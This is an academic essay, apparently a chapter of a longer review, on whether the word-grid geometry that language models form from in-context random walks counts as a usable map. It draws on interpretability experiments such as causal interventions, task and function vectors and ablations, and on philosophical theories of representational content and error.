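Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm fits any network, under fairly mild assumptions, if there is no limit on how complicated this map may be. They then trained flexible maps for the name-prediction task that Makelov and colleagues used. The maps matched an algorithm to language models with 100% accuracy even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

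A flexible map therefore needs the same controls as a flexible probe, such as repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. Wurgaft and colleagues also suggest fitting surfaces to the activations that a model naturally produces and allowing interventions only along those surfaces. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise argues that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which interventions one accepts as evidence. It reported no known pretrained language model in which a variable of this kind had a nonlinear form, which is a practical reason to try linear maps first.

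Experiments that ablate or patch principal components of the word grid use simple linear directions, so Sutter's proof doesn't undermine them. The proof would be a serious problem for an experiment that trained a large network to turn Llama's activations into grid coordinates, changed the coordinates and converted them back. Llama might then predict the right neighbours because the added network had learned the map.

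## Testing whether the information can be used in a different task

Even a perfect intervention on the word grid would show only that the pattern helps the model predict the next word of a walk. People usually expect a map to help with more than one task. Yetman argued, for example, that a map of Toronto should help with any trip. If the grid in a model's activations is a map, it should also help the model answer other questions about the grid.

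Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, drew a similar distinction in 2003, which Spurrett explains in *The Natural History of Desire*. Sterelny's "detection systems" go straight from a cue to a response. An ant that smells a dead nestmate and carries it out of the nest may need only a detection system, with no internal state that means "this is a corpse" separately from "take this away". Belief-like states respond to several kinds of evidence and can lead to a wider range of behaviours. Sterelny expects them to evolve where simple cues don't reveal what matters. In the graph-tracing task, by contrast, copying is enough, so the task doesn't reward a state with wider uses.

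*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* calls a representation *deployable* in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and *inert* there if it doesn't. A representation is *flexibly deployable* if it is deployable in contexts other than the one that produced it. The same pattern can therefore be deployable when the model continues a walk through a grid of words, but inert when someone asks which word is two squares below "apple". "Representation" is used here in its loose engineering sense, so these claims are purely causal and can be tested without choosing a theory of content.

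### Predicting the next word a little later

The first experiment by Lepori and colleagues barely changes the original task. They used chat models (three sizes of Gemma 3, and OLMo-2-13B) and put the walk either at the start of the model's own reply or in the user's message. If the walk is in the reply, the model continues it directly. If it is in the user's message, several formatting tokens follow before the model answers with a valid next word. For each model and graph, they chose the prompt length at which the geometry best matched the graph, then tried 1,000 arrangements of the words.

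The models reliably named a neighbour when the walk was in the reply, but did poorly when it was in the user's message. (The paper plots the accuracies without listing the numbers.) Worse geometry can't explain the lower accuracy, because Dirichlet energy and the correlation between distances were about the same in both conditions, with a slight advantage for the user's message. Extending the walk to 1,500 words didn't help.

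As in Arditi's ablations, a clear grid in the activations was not enough for good predictions. But we can't conclude from this result whether the model has a map. An induction head at the last word of a walk takes its query from that word. If formatting tokens come after "apple", the model produces its answer at a formatting token and must bring "apple" forward to that position before it can look up what followed it earlier in the walk. A model with a map would have the same problem, because its prediction would depend on the current location on the map. Three of the four commercial models tested, all from 2025, did well at this task.

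### Two steps down

A harder test, which Lepori and colleagues call *adaptive world modeling*, requires the model to do something it did not have to do during the walk. After the walk, the prompt gives several pairs of words that follow an unstated rule, such as "two steps down", and then a new word. The model has to infer the rule and apply it to the new word. The words are unrelated in meaning, so the model can learn the layout only from the walk.

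The open models did badly on most versions. Their best scores, about 40%, were on the 4-by-4 grid with the one-step and two-step rules. Even these scores are less impressive than they look. Under a one-step rule, the answer is always a neighbour of the word in question, and the two have usually appeared side by side in the walk. A model that picked a neighbour at random would score 33.3% on the 4-by-4 grid, 31.2% on the 5-by-5 grid and just over 50% on the lines.

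That strategy fails for two steps, but Matsutani and colleagues describe another shortcut. Only eight words on a 4-by-4 grid have a word two squares below them, which gives eight pairs that share no words. The prompt shows six of these pairs and asks for the missing word of a seventh, so thirteen of the sixteen words have already appeared. A model that never repeats a word can guess from the remaining three and be right a third of the time without using the walk, so a score of 40% is not much better than guessing.

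Lepori and colleagues checked several explanations for the failure:

- **The rule might be too hard to infer.** When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so most of the difficulty lay elsewhere.
- **The layout might not reach the example pairs.** They compared the activations for words in the pairs with those for the same words in the walk. The pairs matched the grid less well.
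- **The models might not realise that the pairs have anything to do with the walk.** The team put three other walks with example pairs before the question, all using the same words in the same places. The models still did poorly.
- **The walk might be too short.** A 1,500-word walk didn't help Gemma-3-27B.

They conclude that representations learned in context are "largely inert". Their evidence for this is indirect, because inertness is a claim about causes and they didn't change the activations. A pattern could influence an answer even if the answer is still wrong. They did establish that the information isn't in a form these models can reliably use for this task.

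They also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy dropped sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were almost always right when the prompt gave the layout, so again the difficulty wasn't in applying the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. Even when told the grid's size and that the examples moved from one position to another, the models didn't reach perfect accuracy.

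Reasoning models have improved so much since 2025 that these failures are weak evidence about current ones. The test also provides little evidence about activations, whether a model passes or fails, because a reasoning model can write down which words are neighbours and work from that written map.

### Demonstrations from other grids

In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues got better results by changing the prompt. They put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, example pairs and correct answer. The words had different places in each demonstration, so the model couldn't copy an earlier answer. Accuracy on the two-step rule rose in nine models from seven families, even when the demonstrations used graphs of a different shape from the one in the question. With 32 demonstrations, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with its written reasoning turned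 off and its answers limited to 16 tokens.

Lepori and colleagues' finding that even the best models can't do this on grids is therefore out of date, at least when the prompt includes enough demonstrations. Much of the improvement came from elimination, though. When the team shuffled the final walk, which destroys most of the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did almost as well, apparently because they had learned from the demonstrations not to repeat words. The commercial models did clearly worse, so they were using the order of the words in the walk.

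Does using the walk in this way require a map? Matsutani and colleagues say that copying a single step can't solve a two-step task, and they left out questions in which the answer occurred exactly two places from the word in question. But a model could look up the neighbours of a word's neighbours and then eliminate the words already used. Suppose the walk has shown every link on the 4-by-4 grid. In 36 of the 56 possible combinations of a question and a left-out pair, only one of the three remaining words is two steps away. In another 14 there are two such words, and in 6 all three qualify. With a random choice in the unclear cases, the expected score is

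$$\frac{36 + \tfrac{14}{2} + \tfrac{6}{3}}{56} \approx 80\%.$$

A model could reach this score without any notion of "down" and without the grid-shaped arrangement in its activations. A set of links that a model can follow in any order does seem to be a map already, in the form of a list instead of a picture. But the vehicle of that map would be whatever records the individual links, perhaps the tags from previous-token heads, and the geometry of the averages could still be a by-product.

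The demonstrations improved the answers without improving the geometry. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a probe that predicts which words are neighbours scored 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16, where 0.5 is chance. But the pattern moved to different directions. In the last layer, the two-dimensional subspaces the probe found with zero and 16 demonstrations had an overlap of only 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.88 between 16 and 32. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the move puts the information where later computations can use it. This is possible, but the move and the better answers may just occur together, since adding thousands of words to a prompt is likely to change the activations in many ways.

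Their ablations provide more direct evidence. The table shows the average fall in the log probability of the right answer for Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 grid. A fall of 0.1 means the probability dropped by about a tenth.

| Directions removed | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Graph directions | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Random directions | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Without demonstrations, removing the graph directions did less damage than removing random ones in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and graph. This is better evidence that the directions are inert than Lepori and colleagues had. With sixteen demonstrations, the damage from removing the graph directions increased relative to the damage from removing random ones in all 15 combinations, and the increase was statistically significant in 12.

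However, the shift came mostly from the control. Removing random directions became less harmful in all 15 combinations, while removing the graph directions became more harmful in only eight. Demonstrations seem to make the model less sensitive to disturbance in general, but not to disturbance of the graph directions. This is some evidence that the model uses those directions more, assuming the extra robustness would otherwise have protected them too. It is much too weak to show that the model finds its answers on a map.

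### Why the information stays put

Lepori's results fit the idea that the model had only a record of which word followed which, not a map. The model could use such a record easily at the end of a walk, less easily after a user's message, and very little when applying a rule about directions. The later results don't rule this out, because the model could have produced them by chaining lookups.

Another possibility is that the map forms too deep in the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, the grid is clear after layer 26 of 32. An attention head reads the activations at earlier positions as they are at the start of its own layer, so a later word can use that pattern only in the last six layers. Those are few layers in which to infer a rule, move two squares and choose a word. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the information available to earlier layers might help, but they didn't try it. Depth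 is a less convincing explanation for Qwen3-4B, where the probe did as well at layer 20 as at the last layer, 36.

A model might also have usable information but not treat it as relevant, and the evidence from demonstrations suggests that this is part of the problem. With sixteen demonstrations, the position that produces the answer attended more to the walk and less to the example pairs, and the words in the pairs came to match the grid more closely. Lepori and colleagues saw roughly the opposite in the models that failed. Their own attempt to make the connection clear with three earlier tasks didn't work, but it used different models and fewer demonstrations.

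These explanations can all be partly true, and the answer probably depends on the model. In the small open models, so much of the improvement comes from elimination that there is little reason to think they have a map they could use if prompted differently. The larger models can combine links from a walk to answer a new question, but no one has examined their internal activity to find out how.

### States that do travel

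Researchers have found other states that form in context and still work when moved to a different prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the model should answer "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, recorded the activation at the last arrow partway through the network, and inserted it at the arrow in a prompt that contained only "Corn →". That prompt had no examples, so any information about the task had to come from the inserted activation, which they called a *task vector*.

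Across 18 simple tasks, models given the inserted vector instead of examples kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither the vector nor examples, accuracy was 10–20%. The vector could also override examples. When the prompt's examples showed choosing the last item of a list and the inserted vector came from a task of choosing the first, the model chose the first item 78% of the time.

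*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* uses a related method to find attention heads that carry information about a task. The researchers gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then added up the average outputs of the most effective heads to get a *function vector* for the task. On questions that the models could answer when given ten examples, using this vector with no examples raised accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a word means, it gave the word's opposite 55% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

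Whether moving an activation to a new prompt restores a task depends on which token the activation came from. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave Gemma 3 models lists of questions and answers and tested the activations at each formatting token. Once the prompt had included a full example, a linear decoder could tell which of 14 tasks the model was doing from the activation at almost any of these tokens. But moving the activation to a new prompt generally restored the task only if the activation came from the colon just before the answer.

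Li and colleagues suspected that the decoder's accuracy came partly from vocabulary, since translation and counting tasks contain different words. The decoder remained accurate on tasks that share a vocabulary, so vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. The vectors sometimes carried only part of a task. When a prompt asked for several different operations in a row, the vector from the colon restored only the first, and the model prepared the later ones at the commas between answers. On two counting tasks, the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy with examples. Li and colleagues moved one activation at one layer, so their test could show no effect from a state that matters but is spread over several tokens.

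The same caution applies to the word grid. Researchers usually measure its geometry at the words of the walk, but the model answers a two-step question at a much later position. A usable state might exist only at that later position, and only briefly.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found a vector that can be moved between prompts and carries even less information than a task vector. The prompts listed facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", and ended with a question about one of the people. Zhou measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from the first fact to the second. The average of this change over many lists is an *ordinal vector*. If a new list begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, and the question is about Petra, adding this vector to the activation at the end of the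 prompt should make the model answer "amaranth".

With four facts in each new list, the vectors led to the intended answer in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. Vectors computed from the question alone also failed, so the effect depends on the model processing the question together with the facts. To separate the order of facts from the order of names, Zhou used lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Here Carol is the third person named but appears in the second fact. In Qwen, vectors chosen by the order of facts worked in 65.3% of cases, while vectors chosen by the order of names never worked.

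The success rate in Llama fell to 14% when the facts appeared in short paragraphs with unrelated sentences between them. Success also depends heavily on the layer. In a test on Gemma, the vector worked 44% of the time after one layer and never after the next, by which point the activations had begun to carry the answer itself.

These states transfer well partly because they contain little information themselves and act as pointers to information stored elsewhere. A task vector for capital cities doesn't need to contain any capitals, since those are stored in the model's weights. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is just a linear combination of the demonstrations before it. The ordinal vector for "second fact" doesn't contain amaranth, because the new prompt supplies it. By contrast, the layout of sixteen words on a grid isn't stored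 in the model's weights, so a map that worked in a different task would have to contain the whole layout.

Pointers also have a format that is easier to use than the word grid's. "Second fact" corresponds to roughly the same direction in every list, so a component with fixed weights can learn to respond to it. Ransome found that the plane of the word grid, however, changes when the words change places.

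The success of task vectors is therefore no reason to expect that the grid can be used in other tasks. Task vectors also don't quite fit what Sterelny had in mind, because each one does the same job in many contexts. The antonym vector, for example, produces antonyms wherever researchers insert it. Lepori and colleagues, by contrast, asked whether one state can do several jobs.

### Does a representation need more than one use?

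Some accounts don't require a representation to be usable in more than one task. According to *Teleosemantics*, a book chapter on the theory of that name, representations are states whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways that suit certain conditions. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, each of which prompts a different response. On this theory, the leopard call can be about leopards even if prompting that response is its only use. Harding's criteria, which tie representation to a task, also allow a representation to have only one use. If the word grid guides next-word prediction and has the function of doing so, it could meet either standard even if it had no other use.

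Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, requires more flexibility, at least for states that specify what to do rather than how things are. Such a state counts as a representation only if it helps bring about an outcome in a way that isn't tied to any particular behaviour. It still doesn't have to be used in several tasks, because the system may be pursuing the same outcome under varying conditions. A task vector looks like a reasonable candidate, since the same antonym vector leads to "cold" after "hot" and to "down" after "up".

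Sterelny requires a range of uses only for belief-like states, not for every internal signal that guides behaviour. But *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition* argues that Sterelny's definition of decoupled representation fails to capture belief-like states, and that nearly all multicellular animals have decoupled representations when the idea is properly understood. If so, passing a test of this kind requires much less than having beliefs does.

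A pattern that fails to transfer may still represent something, but the claim that it does has to be limited to the task in which the pattern works. Success would be informative for two reasons. First, a single description, such as "the model has a map of the grid", would explain several abilities that would otherwise each need their own explanation. Second, success would rule out the main worry about patching the last word of a walk, which is that the patch only carries over a finished prediction, because a list of likely next words wouldn't answer a question about what is two steps down.

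The best test of this would combine the existing experiments. A researcher would find the directions in which the grid appears during a walk, use them to move "apple" to another square, and then ask for the word two steps below it. If the answer changed to match the new square while the record of which word followed which in the walk stayed intact, it would be hard to argue that the geometry is only a by-product. Matsutani and colleagues removed such directions and found that answers got somewhat worse, but they didn't move a word to a new square and check whether the answer changed to match.

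## Working out what the pattern is about and whether it can be wrong

Even if moving "apple" to another square of the word grid changed the model's answers to match, we wouldn't know what the pattern is about. It could be about the words in the text, the grid behind them or something else. Whether a given activation counts as a mistake depends on which of these the pattern is about.

### Candidate contents

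Take the activation at one occurrence of "apple", just after the word "bird". It could have at least four contents.

| Candidate content | What the activation would mean |
|---|---|
| The preceding word | The word just before this one was "bird". |
| Transition frequencies | In this text, "apple" comes next to "bird" and "house" often, and never next to "sand". |
| Position on the graph | "Apple" is one step from "bird" and "house", and three steps from "sand". |
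| Something outside the text | The things these words stand for are next to each other in some real place. |

At most, the activation could be about where "apple" stands relative to the other words, not about its row and column in the grid. Rotating or flipping the grid gives eight versions that all produce the same walks with the same probabilities, so nothing in the walk distinguishes the top row from the bottom one.

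The candidates may also need different vehicles. A single activation can carry information about the word just before it, but frequencies show up most clearly in averages over many occurrences, and the model may never compute those averages.

### Why correlation can't choose between them

Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*, which the earlier example of a cow mistaken for a horse at night illustrates, is the standard reason for not using correlations to decide what a state is about. In Millière and Buckner's version, flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do. If the state were about whatever it correlates with, it would be about "flies or bees" and could never be wrong. Landau and Keren describe a related difficulty. A dog triggers a brain state by way of reflected light and an image on the retina, and the brain state correlates with all three, so the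 correlations don't settle which one it is about.

Both difficulties apply to the word grid. Suppose the walk contains a misprint, so that "sand" follows "apple" although the two aren't neighbours, and the activation at "sand" shifts towards "apple". This is a mistake if the activation is about neighbours on the grid, but it is correct if the activation is about "neighbours on the grid, or words that a misprint has put together". The activation also correlates with every stage of the process that causes it, in which a program places the words on a grid, takes a step and prints a word, and then an attention head copies information about the word before it.

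Better measurements wouldn't show whether the activations represent neighbours on the grid or words that have occurred side by side. In a walk of 1,400 words on the 4-by-4 grid, every link has almost certainly occurred, so these are the same pairs of words. A probe trained to detect grid neighbours would be the same as one trained to detect words that have occurred together, because both would be trained on the same activations with the same labels.

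Ablation can have this weakness too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites Harding's criticism of iterative null-space projection, which removes the directions that reveal a property. Harding argues that the method does not distinguish the content a researcher has proposed from other contents that accompany it. On the grid, removing the directions that reveal neighbours also removes what they reveal about word pairs.

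### What the pattern is for

Teleosemantic theories try to solve the disjunction problem by appealing to function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories make content depend at least partly on functions of the kind biologists talk about. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood. It also makes a thumping noise, but that isn't why animals with hearts survived.

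Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Shea in settling the frog's case by looking at what stabilised the behaviour in the past. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit persisted because those things were usually nutritious. A frog that catches something that isn't nutritious has therefore failed, even if the thing was small, black and flying. Shea accepts three such stabilising processes: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to the survival of the individual system.

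Training a language model counts as such a process, as Goldstein and Levinstein argued, but training shaped the weights. The pattern itself has no such history, because the arrangement of sixteen words on a grid is new in each experiment and the pattern lasts only as long as the prompt.

Each new word of the walk in the prompt shows whether the last prediction was right, which is a kind of feedback. However, the weights stay fixed and information only travels forwards through the text, so the activation at an earlier word stays the same whether or not the prediction made there was right. Nothing in the pattern seems to persist because it led to a correct prediction. This might change if later heads paid more attention to positions where the model had predicted well, but nobody has shown that they do.

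Ruth Millikan's idea of a *derived function* is more promising. One of Millikan's examples is a chameleon whose skin has a mechanism for matching whatever the animal sits on. If the chameleon sits on a surface that no chameleon has met before, its skin takes on a new pattern. No ancestor ever had that pattern, but it still has the function of matching the surface, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of producing matches. (Real chameleons change colour largely to signal to one another, but this doesn't affect the point.)

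The previous-token head fits this model well. When it tags "apple" with "comes after bird" in a random walk, the tag is new, but it has the derived function of matching the preceding word because training shaped the head to produce such matches.

The result is less clear if content depends on the behaviour that a state guides, as it does on the account in *Teleosemantics*. The tag could then mean that "apple" is likely to follow "bird". *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, by Mallory, treats the vectors that models assign to words as what Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe something and direct what happens next. Mallory takes them to describe the contexts in which words appear. Mallory analyses one algorithm for producing word vectors, so the analysis doesn't cover patterns that form within a prompt, but by analogy it would support reading the tag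 as being about transition frequencies rather than positions on a graph.

For the grid to be about positions on the graph, some mechanism in the model would need the function of matching activations to the layout behind a text. This is plausible because training data includes travel directions and records of board games, where a hidden layout helps predict the next word. If training kept the heads that pull neighbouring words together because they tracked such layouts, the grid would have the derived function of matching the layout behind the walk. But if training kept them because they supply tags for copying, the grid is a side effect, like the thumping of the heart. A researcher could test this by removing the heads that produce the grid and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting ordinary texts with phrases to copy or those with a hidden layout. The result would be only indirect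 evidence of why training kept the heads, because the test measures what they do now.

Designers' intentions are another possible source of function. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* says that a language model's proper function is the one its designers intended, which is to produce true sentences relevant to particular queries. Such intentions may give a chatbot's answers a function, but the developers of Llama-3.1-8B had no intentions about grids of random words.

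### Swampman and the word grid

Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is a well-known challenge to any theory that explains content by history. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. The copy behaves like a person, but it has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so according to classical teleosemantics its states have no content.

The equivalent for a language model would be a file of random numbers that happened to match all eight billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B. A model running on those numbers would produce the same grid from the same walk, and every intervention would have the same effect. Under teleosemantics, its activations would still have no content, though Llama's might.

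According to Landau and Keren, Shea replies that Swampman does lack settled content at first, but can acquire some as it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Landau and Keren see this as good news for artificial systems, since it means functions needn't come from biological evolution.

Shea's answer is reasonable for an organism that goes on living, but it doesn't directly apply to the word grid, which disappears at the end of the prompt, before any feedback could stabilise it. A follower of Shea would have to find the grid's function in the training of the attention heads that produce it, much as Millikan would.

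The reply also implies that two models can behave identically but differ in content, at least for a while. This is awkward if content is meant to help predict what a model will do, since no experiment on the activations could detect the difference. It is less awkward if content is meant to explain why the model has the mechanism, because the random file lacks that kind of explanation.

### Whether the model uses the resemblance

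The grid seems to suit a different family of theories, according to which a set of states represents a domain partly because relations among the states mirror relations in the domain. The standard example is the rat's place cells, each of which is active when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections, so the connections mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning that Williams cites, the network of cells can run "offline" to find the shortest way to a goal.

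Almost anything mirrors something, so Williams requires more than mirroring for representation. The system's processing must also be sensitive to the relations among its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the domain. Shea gives an example that shows why the processing matters. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and the differences happen to mirror something in the environment. Nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so the colour differences can't be how it represents anything.

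For the word grid, the relation is the distance between activations. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that attention heads make this kind of relation usable. A head compares two positions with a dot product, and dot products are closely related to distances:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot y.$$

For two vectors of fixed length, a larger dot product means a smaller distance. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress the input so far into one hidden vector and have no operation for comparing the vectors of two words.

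But a head may not use these distances, even if it could. A head first multiplies the activations by its query and key matrices, which in Llama-3.1-8B keep at most 128 directions out of 4,096. If the grid's directions aren't among those 128, the attention score is the same wherever the words sit on the grid. Attention also compares individual activations, whereas the pictures of the grid show averages. Mallory's argument is a good reason to look for heads that respond to distances on the grid, but finding one would take an experiment.

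Mallory uses this point to distinguish two formats. A system of states has an *analogue* format if its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents. It becomes a *structural* representation only if some computation uses the relations among the states. Corey Maley argued in 2026 that there is no such distinction. Maley also argued that the mirroring should be a homomorphism, which allows several states to stand for the same thing, rather than an isomorphism, which pairs each state with a different thing.

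Mallory accepts the change to homomorphism but keeps the distinction between formats. Both decisions seem right for the word grid. "Apple" has a different activation at each occurrence, so dozens of activations would have to stand for one square, and requiring a one-to-one pairing would rule the grid out for no good reason. The distinction between formats is useful because it is easy to confuse finding that the activations form a grid with finding that the model computes with the distances in it.

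Even if a model is sensitive to these distances, its success might depend on a different resemblance. Williams gives the example of distances in a frog's brain that happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. That match does not help explain how the frog catches flies. More realistically, a model's activations may mirror the statistics of text, which in turn mirror the world, and the activations' resemblance to the world would then be a side effect. The word grid has the same problem. The activations may mirror how often words occur together, and these frequencies mirror the grid because the walk follows it.

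Williams proposes varying the two resemblances separately to see which has more effect on success. This requires a case where they differ. Among countries and cities, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra. On the grid, a researcher could bias the walk so that it crosses the link between "apple" and "bird" ten times as often as the link between "apple" and "house". Both words would still be one step from "apple", but "bird" would occur next to it more often. The researcher could then shift the activations towards equal spacing or towards spacing that matches the frequencies, and measure which shift improves the predictions.

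Chen and colleagues came fairly close to this in 2023 with two language models and real cities. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. But Williams points out that they didn't test the rival structure, the statistics of which place names occur together. Chen and colleagues also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

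A study by Merullo and colleagues shows what sensitivity to a relation might look like. When a model was asked for the capital of Poland and answered "Warsaw", certain layers added a particular vector to the activation. Adding the same vector when the model was about to output "China" made it output "Beijing", though the method had no effect in 37% of cases. If the word grid worked like this, adding a single vector to any word's activation would move it one square along and change the model's predictions to match.

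### Meaning from relations alone

Conceptual role semantics, the view that inspired Park and colleagues, is attractive partly because it doesn't require every concept to refer to something in the world, as Millière and Buckner explain when discussing Piantadosi and Hill's work. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machines exist. Similarly, "apple" could have a new meaning within a prompt even if no real grid exists.

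The view has trouble with change, however. If a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, any revision affects every meaning in the system, a problem philosophers call *holism*. Each step of the walk slightly alters the frequencies and probably the activations, so all sixteen words would change their meanings at every step. A researcher who averages the activations for "apple" would be averaging states with different contents. A defender could reply that the contents stay similar enough to count as the same, but would then need a way to measure how similar two contents are.

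Truth is a bigger problem. We may learn from the relations among sixteen states that one is related to four others, but not what would make this correct. The same network of relations would fit sixteen street corners, sixteen squares of a chessboard or sixteen people who know their neighbours. Millière and Buckner also report that Ned Block, an early proponent of this approach, questioned whether conceptual role is content at all or merely helps determine it.

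This makes it hard to describe errors. If the activation for "apple" moves to another square, its relations to the other words change. On a strict version of the view, it now has a different meaning and isn't wrong about the old one. Calling the move an error requires something outside the network that determines where "apple" ought to be, such as the walk itself or a function.

### Content beyond the text

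The word grid exists only in the researchers' program and in the walks the program produces. For most words, though, there is something outside the text that a model's states could be about, and philosophers disagree about whether a system that only reads text can represent it.

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols that a program manipulates could refer to anything. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up string after string of characters without learning what any of them refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about the vectors in a language model. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the basic one is reference, the link between a representation and the thing it is about. Linking a word to an image doesn't solve the problem, because the image is another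 internal state, and we would have to explain what that state is about.

For Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and was selected for carrying that information. They argue that text can provide the information because people who live in the world write it. Humans also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments, though they admit that a language model's complete reliance on such sources is a substantial difference.

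For selection, they rely mainly on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If this training rewards factual accuracy, then states that carry information about the world persist because they lead to true answers. Williams reaches a similar conclusion with an example. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. "Warsaw" is still the most likely continuation of a text about Poland's capital, so saying it counts as success for a model trained only to predict text but as failure for a model trained to give true answers.

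Doubts remain about both parts of this argument. Patrick Butlin questioned in 2021 whether predicting the next token could give a model's states the function of representing the world, so the argument depends heavily on post-training. Lisa Titus argues that statistical properties of language explain the behaviour of language models better than meanings do. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is sceptical about post-training too, arguing that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and annotations, rather than towards the world.

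The last objection is strong when the reward comes from people's opinions, because training will then reinforce any false belief the raters share. It seems weaker when the reward comes from something else, such as whether a program runs correctly. Even with human raters, one could reply that people's beliefs about capital cities are mostly true because they depend on the facts, so the facts still help explain what training selects.

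Post-training can't have connected the pattern in the main word-grid results to anything outside the text, because Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, trained on text but not turned into a chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction alone might sometimes be enough to make that connection, especially in restricted domains. For example, a model trained on the moves of a board game may develop states that track the board because this helps it predict the next move. But that argument depends on training in the domain itself, and Llama wasn't trained on these grids, so there is little reason to think that the pattern is about anything beyond the text.

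Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider that a model's contents may not match human concepts at all. This seems quite likely for the grid. If a model uses the averages, they may be about something like "which words have recently appeared near many of the same words", a mixture of frequency and position that has no ordinary name.

### An error test for the grid

A prediction on the grid could be wrong because the activation for "apple" is in the wrong place, or because it is in the right place but later layers use it incorrectly. Ruyant discusses a similar distinction in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to find their way around Brussels will get lost because they are misusing the map, not because it is inaccurate.

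A test could separate these explanations by adapting the procedure that Harding and others proposed for grammatical number:

1. Using prompts on which the model predicts well, find the usual place of each word for one arrangement of the grid. Do this at a middle layer, before the activation contains a finished prediction.
2. On new prompts with the same arrangement, collect cases where the model's most likely next word isn't a neighbour of the current one.
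3. Check whether the current word's activation is closer to the place of another word, one that does have the wrong prediction as a neighbour. This should happen more often than when the model is right.
4. Move the activation back to its usual place along the grid's directions only, and let the remaining layers run.
5. For comparison, move it equally far in a random direction, and also towards the same word's usual place in a *different* arrangement. The second control matters because the correction might work simply by making the activation more like "apple" in general.

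If only the real correction fixes the model's predictions, some of its errors come from activations being in the wrong place. If the activations are usually in the right place when the model is wrong, those errors usually arise later in the model's computation.

The wrong words alone would be less informative. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every neighbour of a black square is white. So if "apple" is misplaced by one square, a model that reads the map will predict either "apple" itself or a word two steps away, never a real neighbour. But a previous-token head that sometimes copied from two places back would make the same mistakes without any map. The correction in step 4 is therefore essential, and it should leave the tags for the preceding word unchanged.

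What counts as an error still depends on what we assume the pattern is about. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the sixteen words name shops in a real town and that someone wrote the text while walking around it.

| Situation | Transition frequencies | Position on the graph | Shops in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one misprint, "sand" sits slightly closer to "apple" | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
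| "Apple" sits much closer to "bird" than to "house", because the walk crosses that link more often | Right | Wrong, if distance stands for number of steps | Wrong, if the shops are equally far apart |
| Two shops have swapped places since the walk, and the activations match the old layout | Right | Right | Wrong |
| "Apple" sits where "sand" usually does, for no reason in the text | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

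If an activation's content is the preceding word, none of these situations settles whether it can be wrong, because it is wrong only if it carries the tag of a different word.

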